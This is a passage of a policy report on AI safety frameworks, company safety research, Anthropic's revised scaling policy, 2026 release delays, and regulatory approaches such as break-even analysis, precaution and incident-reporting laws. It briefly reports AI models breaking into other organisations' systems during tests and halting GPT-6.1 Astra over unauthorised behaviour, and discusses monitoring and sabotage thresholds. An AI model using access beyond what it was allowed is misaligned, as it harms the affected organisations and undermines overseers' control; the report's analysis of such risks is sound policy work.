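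The effects on security were more mixed. The ASL-3 target focused attention on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to copy out a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that the company may have underinvested in many small, "unsexy" improvements that would help against all kinds of attack. By the reasoning in the first section, that would be a poor choice, because ordinary security improvements are the most likely to pay for themselves.

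### What companies chose to publish

Frameworks cover only the dangers that companies have agreed to name. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a wider view of the companies' priorities. The study, written for a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted three leading developers' publications on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be badly misused.

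The researchers searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with a large online archive of papers, for work from January 2022 to July 2024. They counted a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 relevant papers and assigned each to the category that fitted best, using a language model to check their choices.

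| Research area | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training on people's judgements, including when people struggle to judge the answer | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out from a model's internal numbers what it believes and how it reasons | 19 |
| Robustness | Improving behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
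| Power-seeking tendencies | Detecting and inhibiting attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are intrinsically safe, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous abilities from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Creating small examples of deception to test remedies on | 1 |
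| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each kind of research might benefit a company by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation, or making its products more useful. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design had few or no papers, and that companies' incentives to work on them were unlikely to grow much. These areas might therefore progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities.

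Commercial motive explains the top row well, but not completely. Training on human feedback made chatbots both more useful and less likely to embarrass their makers. But the category also includes *debate*, in which two copies of an AI criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, and the researchers considered debate too undeveloped to help products already on the market.

Interpretability came second with 19 papers, although a tool for reading a model's internal reasoning doesn't obviously help to sell the model. Laws that require companies to explain automated decisions could give them a reason to develop one. Interpretability research is also safer to publish than some work on robustness, which would show attackers what they have to defeat. The table may therefore partly reflect what companies were willing to reveal, and the number of papers is a poor measure of how much money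 they spent.

The incentive analysis isn't a strong test of the theory either. The researchers who counted the papers also judged the incentives, and they left out the values of the companies' founders and staff, even though all three companies were founded partly to reduce AI risk. They also warn that the study can't identify good funding opportunities by itself, since an area may be neglected because it is unpromising.

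These counts are now out of date in at least one area. They included no papers on controlling untrusted AIs as of mid-2024, but by 2026 Anthropic was planning to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by employees and by the AI systems themselves. Delaney and colleagues had left this area off their list of three, which implies that they expected companies to gain a reason to pursue it. A company that lets AI agents do much of its research has an immediate interest in knowing what they are doing.

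There is some evidence for the reputational motive too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes Dario Amodei's account of how Anthropic uses it. When a new recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but notes that candidates have a reason to cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The tactic also favours practices that recruits have heard of, which probably doesn't help the small security improvements that Karnofsky thinks were neglected.

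### The Responsible Scaling Policy after its rewrite

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. But even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

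Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, organised the policy around the exception. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table shows the version in force since 8 July 2026.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
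| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, extended to well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| AI with extensive access and enough skill to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
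| AI that can replace the company's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment systematically and publish the findings | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself |

In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard by itself but won't guarantee it. The gap between commitment and recommendation is widest in the last row, where the company promises projects and reports, but the recommendation is to make a convincing case that the danger is under control.

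Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the last threshold, or soon will, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A close race against at least one careless rival is more likely, and in that case Anthropic has no obligation to wait, although since April its policy has stated explicitly that it may.

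Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic also says that a single company may be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It cites a RAND report, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

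Karnofsky argues that with any threshold-based policy, everyone at the company has a reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would trigger years of delay. A company's own finding that it doesn't yet need a safeguard is therefore less reliable the more burdensome the safeguard is. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old rules had begun to distort its assessment of risk in this way. The rules also gave little practical guidance, because the next level of security was so demanding that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope not to need the rest soon.

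For example, in a note dated 10 February on its page of policy updates (2026), Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then a threshold in its policy. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Some scrutiny continued, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. But Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the hardest model to clear under the old threshold, was comfortably below the remaining one.

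In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its commitment to pause. A pause would attract attention that a report admitting to high risk would not. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. They wanted more commitments that Anthropic could easily keep on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges for itself whether it has met them.

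On balance, Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they consider a promise that nobody will keep worse than an honest statement of limits. The loss from dropping the old promise therefore depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it under pressure. There were earlier signs that it might not have. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

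Anthropic has replaced the promise with openness, which it has already narrowed a little. In February it committed to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Since July it has been required to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff receive a version with minimal redactions. The company says some of the information is too sensitive for a growing workforce. That may well be true, but fewer people can now check what the public version leaves out.

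### Delays and halted releases in 2026

A company's priorities become clearer when safety requires it to give up something it badly wants. This happened several times in 2026, as incidents came to light in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. OpenAI disclosed one in July, Anthropic three later that month, and Meta and Google followed in August and September.

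On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Halting a finished model is expensive because the company has already paid to train it and gives up the revenue. But customers would have minded the unauthorised behaviour, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

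Anthropic made a different kind of sacrifice by delaying its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety".

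The company is using the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry, so it isn't proof of unusual neglect, but it suggests that the ordinary security work Karnofsky worried about still had many problems to find.

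Anthropic has paused the general release of some new advanced models, and Amodei said that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt.

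Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic gave this kind of loss of ground as a reason for dropping its pause commitment in February, and nobody has reported that either of the two situations in which it must delay had arisen. The company seems to have judged a short delay worthwhile even though its rivals hadn't promised to match it. That is consistent with Karnofsky's argument, which was about pauses that might last for years. It also means that the largest sacrifice for safety Anthropic announced that autumn came from its leaders' judgement rather than a threshold in its framework.

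The most detailed criticism comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a blog post that asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic had also already told investors about the delay. In its prospectus of 26 October, filed before its shares began trading, it said it had put off training a new model by more than a month. The author accepts that some delay probably did happen, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

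Outside evaluators might eventually provide a better check. In September Anthropic promised some of them access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz says AI companies haven't fully provided such access, partly to protect trade secrets.

The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that afternoon for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. Tech Trenches also points out that the products bringing in revenue arrived on time, including new versions of two leading models on 9 November. The delayed model would not have been on sale for months anyway. A company that wanted to give up some speed at the least immediate expense would delay a model like that. This is sensible by Karnofsky's standard of business pain, but it also makes the sacrifice look smaller than the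 headlines suggested.

The formal framework may soon matter more. A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Under Anthropic's policy, the last threshold in the table is crossed if the pace of overall AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. METR's figure doesn't show that this has happened, because it covers a narrower set of tasks and uses the pace a year earlier as its baseline, while Anthropic's baseline is the pace before AI contributed much to research. But the two measures are close enough that whether the most expensive row applies depends on the exact definition, and Anthropic both writes that definition and judges whether its models meet it.

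### Before and after an incident

Developers adopted several important measures without a public disaster forcing them to. OpenAI trained its models on human feedback because customers preferred the results. Anthropic wrote its framework in 2023 and turned on its weapons classifiers in 2025 without waiting for an attack. Commercial usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because those classifiers had almost no benefit for users. A published promise and tolerable drawbacks were apparently enough for Anthropic to adopt them.

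Other measures came only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI promised its sycophancy tests after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees, its 14-day wait and its training delay all followed the summer's break-ins. Most of these slow a company down or take skilled people away from building the next model, so they disrupt development much more than a classifier does.

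The order of events doesn't prove that the incidents caused these decisions. Amodei denies that any particular one did, and the models were becoming more capable all year, which would have justified stricter measures anyway. In one clear exception, according to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the July disclosures, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Companies will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety before a danger becomes public, but in 2026 they did so more often afterwards.

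Model weights are not yet fully protected against theft by states. Anthropic's restricted clusters are a step towards that protection, but the full standard is still only a recommendation for the industry in the company's policy.

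## How do regulators choose when the risk cannot be measured?

Only governments can make a recommendation binding on the whole industry. But a rule makes companies pay to prevent a danger that some of them consider imaginary, so regulators usually have to show that the rule is worth the money. They can't rely on personal judgement as a chief executive can, because their argument may have to hold up in court and convince a later government.

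### Cost-benefit analysis and the break-even test

US federal agencies follow *Circular A-4*, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations for the White House. The agency proposing a rule must explain why the rule is needed, compare it with alternatives, and add up the costs and benefits, in dollars where possible.

The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but the White House (2025) issued an executive order telling OMB to revoke the new text and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

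When an agency cannot put a value on a benefit, it can use *break-even analysis* (OMB's term is "threshold analysis") to calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a regulation that costs $105 million a year and reduces pollution in rivers. Officials only have to decide whether cleaner rivers are worth at least that much, without working out their exact value. The break-even probability in the first section applies the same idea to the chance of a harm.

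OMB strongly recommends break-even figures but treats them as only one aid to a decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would go further and let break-even analysis decide nearly every case in which an agency can't fully quantify costs and benefits. That is risky for AI because a larger assumed loss lowers the break-even probability, so a regulator who is free to choose how large a catastrophe to assume can justify almost any rule.

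Circular A-4 also applies only to federal agencies. California and New York did not have to meet its test when they wrote their AI laws, and Congress would not have to either.

### Whether co-benefits count

The 2003 circular tells agencies to consider a rule's important "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks" as well as its direct effects. This report calls the first co-benefits and the second adverse side-effects or backfires. Whether an agency gives co-benefits full weight is a political question, as a long dispute over mercury shows.

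In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the mercury and other hazardous pollutants that coal- and oil-fired power plants could emit. The equipment that removes these pollutants also removes fine particles, which damage people's hearts and lungs. According to the Supreme Court's 2015 opinion in *Michigan v. EPA*, the agency estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, but could quantify only $4 million to $6 million in benefits from reducing hazardous pollutants. Co-benefits, such as those from removing fine particles, raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The rule's measured benefits were therefore at least three times its cost if co-benefits were counted, but only about 1/2,000 of its cost if they were not.

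The Court ruled that EPA had been wrong to ignore cost when it decided to regulate, but did not settle how to treat co-benefits. In 2016 EPA concluded that regulation was still justified. Under President Trump, EPA withdrew that conclusion in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020), comparing the cost mainly with the benefits of reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves. Under President Biden, EPA (2023) restored the 2016 conclusion.

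In February 2026 EPA repealed stricter limits from 2024. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) puts the saving in compliance costs at $670 million. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that this saving runs to 2037 and that mercury emissions in 2035 would be an estimated 23% higher than under the 2024 limits. It also reports that EPA put no dollar value on the harm to health. The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) suggests that EPA may now give less weight to any benefit outside a rule's legal target.

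A respectable argument for that position is that if fine particles do most of the damage, a rule aimed at them would probably reduce them more cheaply than a rule aimed at mercury. The same reasoning underlies the earlier test for pretexts, which is whether the responsible ministry would choose the measure for the co-benefit alone. The argument is a reason to look for a cheaper rule, but it doesn't justify valuing cleaner air at zero when comparing the rules on offer.

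An AI safety measure may be no-regret, meaning worth adopting whatever the risk, only if regulators count all its benefits. Suppose a law aimed at catastrophic misuse requires better computer security, and most of its measurable benefit is fewer ordinary data thefts. An agency that counted only the catastrophes prevented would need to estimate the risk of catastrophe to judge whether the law was worthwhile.

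### Precaution

Some legal scholars think regulators should act on a serious danger even if nobody can say how likely it is. Tokson (2024) makes this case in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, but grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

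Tokson argues that when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers can choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad, a rule decision theorists call *maximin*. Leaving AI alone could at worst lead to extinction, while regulating it would presumably do no worse than slow progress. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving the market alone or waiting to see what happens.

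The argument assumes that regulation has a milder worst case, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) disputes this. Winter and Bullock note that if democracies restricted AI research, it would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so restriction might not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A powerful AI system might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If extinction is possible with or without regulation, the worst outcomes are equally bad and the rule can't decide between the two policies. In their view, excessive regulation of nuclear energy also kept out a clean source of power, and the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Precautionary regulation can do great harm that nobody notices, because the people who die are not recognisable as its victims.

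Tokson needs some idea of probability too, because without the word "nontrivial" his rule would forbid any technology for which someone could imagine a disaster. To show that the risk of extinction is nontrivial, he divides it into the chance that researchers build AI more capable than people, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that we then die out. Each step has some precedent, such as AI systems that already beat people at particular tasks, and invasive species that have driven animals to extinction. These precedents show that the risk isn't zero, but if reasonable people differ by a factor of five about each step, their answers can differ by a factor of 125 when they multiply the three.

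Narayanan and Kapoor object on grounds of legitimacy as well as evidence. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. On this view, paying for defences against AI needs much less justification than requiring a licence to build it. Tokson replies that this principle, if taken seriously, would invalidate a great deal of existing law. He is probably right about the principle as worded, since reasonable people object to many regulations. Still, it seems fair to ask for better evidence before forbidding something than before spending money on defences.

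Precaution works best for measures with a limited downside, such as a duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA, because it's hard to imagine screening causing a disaster. Those measures tend to have low break-even probabilities anyway. Maximin is least useful for licensing or a ban, where regulators most need help with the decision, because the worst cases of regulating and of not regulating are both terrible. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits of the innovation it prevented outweighed the harm it avoided, so they would still have to compare two uncertain quantities.

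### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. They think this favours resilience, which they take to include making harm less likely after a shock as well as limiting its severity. A shock might be the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in what attackers can do. They sort the policies into four groups:

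1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity for later action, through research on AI risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, and better public understanding of AI.
3. Direct defences, including early warning systems, incentives for defenders such as software developers to use AI, legal protection for outside researchers, incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers.
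4. Spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, through competition, openly released models, access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth group would help if AI is an ordinary technology that people can control, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

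Like Clark's list in the first section, this one leaves out cost, so only part of it would meet the stricter definition. Protecting the free press could take a great deal of public money, and governments have argued about fair labour markets for much longer than AI has existed. These may be excellent policies, but a label won't persuade someone who opposes them for other reasons. The measures in the second and third groups are more specific and cheaper, and several appear in the laws discussed below.

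It is harder to say whether resilience can arrive in time. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal partly because its dangers can surprise even its developers. Their main example is computer security. Programs that spread themselves over the internet did billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders benefited because they could use the same tools as attackers, with deeper access to their own systems.

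Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. The comparison is weaker for the gravest harms, because a society can't recover from an engineered epidemic the way a shopping site can come back online. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the steps an attacker must still take after getting advice from an AI. The attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials now. These defences help whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they help much less against a loss of control over AI.

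Kapoor and Narayanan reject what Thompson calls "extraordinary" intervention. They say an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. Nuclear nonproliferation needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked partly because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if openly available models are only months behind the best ones, restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to control what researchers publish and what companies release.

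Governments still spend little on resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way American government works. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to fix their own systems, and somebody can block or delay the work at each stage. A restriction on AI companies may need only a president's signature. It is also more morally satisfying, because the companies creating the risk carry most of the burden. People with opposing views of AI agree on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on these.

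This explanation weakens their own proposal, because even a good policy may come too late if it depends on a government first becoming competent at ordinary policymaking. They answer that making government more competent is worthwhile for every future technology too. That benefit is real, but it could take decades to arrive.

### Radical optionality

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter have the same doubts about prediction, but focus on what a government must have ready if it later needs to restrict AI. Under *radical optionality*, governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that preparing takes years. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to handle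 companies' secrets take a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

Their programme includes reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, secure sharing of information, government testing of models, stronger protection of model weights, and reforms that let agencies hire better people. They also want rules that are easy to update. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but if SB 1047 had become law, correcting its threshold would have taken a new bill.

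#### When waiting is worth it

A numerical example illustrates the case for learning first. The hypothetical access controls from an earlier section cost $200 million a year and halve the risk of a $100 billion harm. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 1%, and a year of good monitoring would reveal which. The controls would lose $200 million a year if the risk is zero and gain $300 million a year if it is 1%, for an average gain of $50 million.

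| Policy | Average net value over two years |
|---|---|
| Impose the controls now and never lift them | $100m |
| Wait a year, then impose them only if the risk is real | $150m |
| Impose them now and lift them after a year if the risk is zero | $200m |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule but worse than a temporary one, so the argument between precaution and optionality depends heavily on whether governments can undo their mistakes. Winter and Bullock say that regulation is "stickier" than people expect, and cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Supporters of precaution can answer that a catastrophe is even harder to undo. The table already includes the chance of a disaster during the year of waiting. But it also assumes that the information arrives on time and that the government acts on it, and waiting is worth nothing if either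 assumption fails.

It's also hard to say what evidence should end the wait. A reader of Bullock's shorter article on the idea pointed out that deciding when to use the new capacity is harder than building it. Winter and Bullock suggest *if-then* rules, which take effect when a stated condition is met, much like the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. But officials could delay declaring that the condition has been met, as companies can with their own thresholds.

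#### How much preparation is too much?

Winter and Bullock use "radical" to mean that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance that it helps with the most important invention in history would justify the spending a thousand times over.

Requiring only a 5% chance of "some" benefit goes too far, because it could justify almost anything if nobody asks how large the benefit is. Measures that pass this test would still compete for the same experts. The test also relies on a probability estimate, which optionality was supposed to make unnecessary. The modest version of the proposal is more persuasive, because a few hundred skilled officials would cost little compared with most public programmes and would be useful if AI became even moderately important.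 According to Winter and Bullock, Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart.

Critics also worry about what a stronger government would do. Bullock describes the libertarian objection as a fear that officials given new powers will imagine reasons to use them. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. They also admit that a government might want those powers in a real emergency. They think testing models and hiring engineers are harder to abuse, and that elected bodies should supervise both.

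Another reader of Bullock's article thought a US Supreme Court ruling would make it very difficult to build an expert staff. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which has policed much of the technology industry, is not politically independent and that the president can remove its members at will. If each new president can replace the people who hold the knowledge, the government has to keep rebuilding the same expertise.

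### What the laws ask for

Winter and Bullock, like Narayanan and Kapoor, support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The first laws on advanced AI consist largely of these measures. These laws differ mainly in how much developers must reveal and to whom.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Companies already did roughly this voluntarily through their frontier safety frameworks. As enacted, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York's law allows 72 hours. SB 53 passed first, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

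The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires much more. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Winter and Bullock, it calls for a detailed safety and security framework and a separate report on how each model complies with that framework. Developers send some of this material to a regulator, the European AI Office. The code also refers to the EU's version of the precautionary principle, which weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to regulate. This version is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to Tokson's rule.

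Published plans let academics, journalists and competitors look for weaknesses at no cost to the government, but companies will leave out anything an attacker or rival could use. Confidential reports can include those details if the regulator can keep them secure. Winter and Bullock think American states generally lack the capacity to do this, so they would leave publication to the states for now and have the federal government collect the confidential reports. The Biden administration proposed a federal rule requiring such reports on safety tests and the protection of model weights, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

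Legal protection for whistleblowers has gaps. SB 53 covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only by employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. An engineer in another team would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of broken laws or regulations. That may not help, because dangerous uses of AI can be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. In August 2026 the EU extended its protection to people who report violations of the AI Act, but that protection generally doesn't cover dangers that violate no EU law. US Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bipartisan bill that would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public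 safety or national security.

### Do these laws really cost little?

Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be "negligible". Their most concrete evidence is the abandoned federal rule, which would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea during the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

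The companies' lack of objection is useful evidence, but counting emails is a poor way to estimate the cost. Engineers have to run the tests described in the email, lawyers have to check the email, and somebody has to investigate each incident before the deadline. The extra cost would be small for developers that already do this work for their own frameworks, but a developer with no framework would have to pay for all of it. If several states wrote different rules, every company would have to prepare several versions.

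Whether the cost is low enough depends on how much risk the law removes. A report prevents nothing by itself, so its effectiveness is roughly:

**e = share of the risk that reports would reveal × chance that someone then prevents the harm**

Suppose that reports would reveal problems behind 10% of the risk, and that officials or companies would fix one in ten of those in time, so *e* is 1%. For a harm of $100 billion, each $1 million of cost not covered by co-benefits raises the break-even probability by 0.1 percentage points. If compliance occupied 20 people across the industry at $300,000 each, the law would cost $6 million a year, and safety alone would justify it only if the risk were at least 0.6%. That is twice the median expert's estimate for a major human-caused epidemic in the surveys described earlier.

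This is less favourable than the first section's example of incident reporting, which assumed that reports removed 5% of the risk. The law would need to cover other harms as well or prevent this one more effectively, and both are plausible. The same reports would cover cyberattacks and runaway agents as well as epidemics, and the second factor in the formula rises if the office that receives them employs people who understand them. If officials fixed half the problems instead of a tenth, the break-even probability would fall from 0.6% to 0.12%. Hiring experts and requiring reports are therefore worth more together than separately, and a state that passes a reporting law without paying for the experts may get very little safety from it.

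Incident reports can also correct a bias in what people know. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, draws its cases from news stories, so it contains whatever journalists found interesting. They also say that strikingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. A mundane failure at six companies might never reach the database, but a legal duty to report would reveal the pattern if the definition of an incident were broad enough. Limiting the definition to catastrophic harm keeps costs down but would miss most such failures.

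### Which provisions pay off

The table applies the report's definitions to society as a whole. Its verdicts are judgements, because these estimates of cost and effectiveness are too rough to give an exact break-even probability for any provision.

| Provision | Gain if no catastrophe comes | Main cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an existing safety plan (SB 53, RAISE) | Customers and investors can compare developers | Legal review; possible false reassurance | Close to no-regret |
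| Protecting employees who report dangers (partly in SB 53) | Managers and regulators learn of ordinary faults and lawbreaking sooner | Some weak lawsuits; risk to trade secrets | Close to no-regret |
| Reporting incidents (SB 53, RAISE) | Other companies can avoid the same failure | Staff time; duplicate reports | Low-regret if experts read the reports |
| Detailed reports on each model (EU code) | Regulators learn how the technology works | More staff time; security of the reports | Low-regret for the largest developers |
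| Expert staff and testing in government | Governments buy and use AI more sensibly | Salaries; scarce specialists | Low-regret |
| Independent audits | More reliable claims about products | Fees; outsiders' access to secrets | Low-regret only if narrow |
| Licences or limits on open models | Little | Lost products; fewer competitors | Depends on a high risk, and may backfire |

The first two provisions come close to no-regret because they require companies to do very little that is new. A published plan still fails the strict test if it makes the public trust a company too much. Whistleblower protection has fewer such problems. Winter and Bullock concede that overly broad protection could help employees take trade secrets, so it seems sensible that the bill covers only those who report "substantial and specific" dangers to an appropriate government agency.

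Audits are harder to classify. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be fairly small in a well-designed system, and some leading companies have asked for audits. Checking that a company follows its own published plan shouldn't cost much, but to check that the plan is good enough, the auditor has to judge how much danger is acceptable, which is the question regulators were trying to avoid.

In the last row, the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what AI turns out to be, so licences cannot be a no-regret measure. A legislature could still write the licensing rules now and have them take effect only if models pass a stated test. This would shorten the delay after a warning and impose little immediate burden. The government would have to run the test itself, because of the bias Karnofsky described in companies' own findings.

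## Which measures do experts rank highest, and how firm are the rankings?

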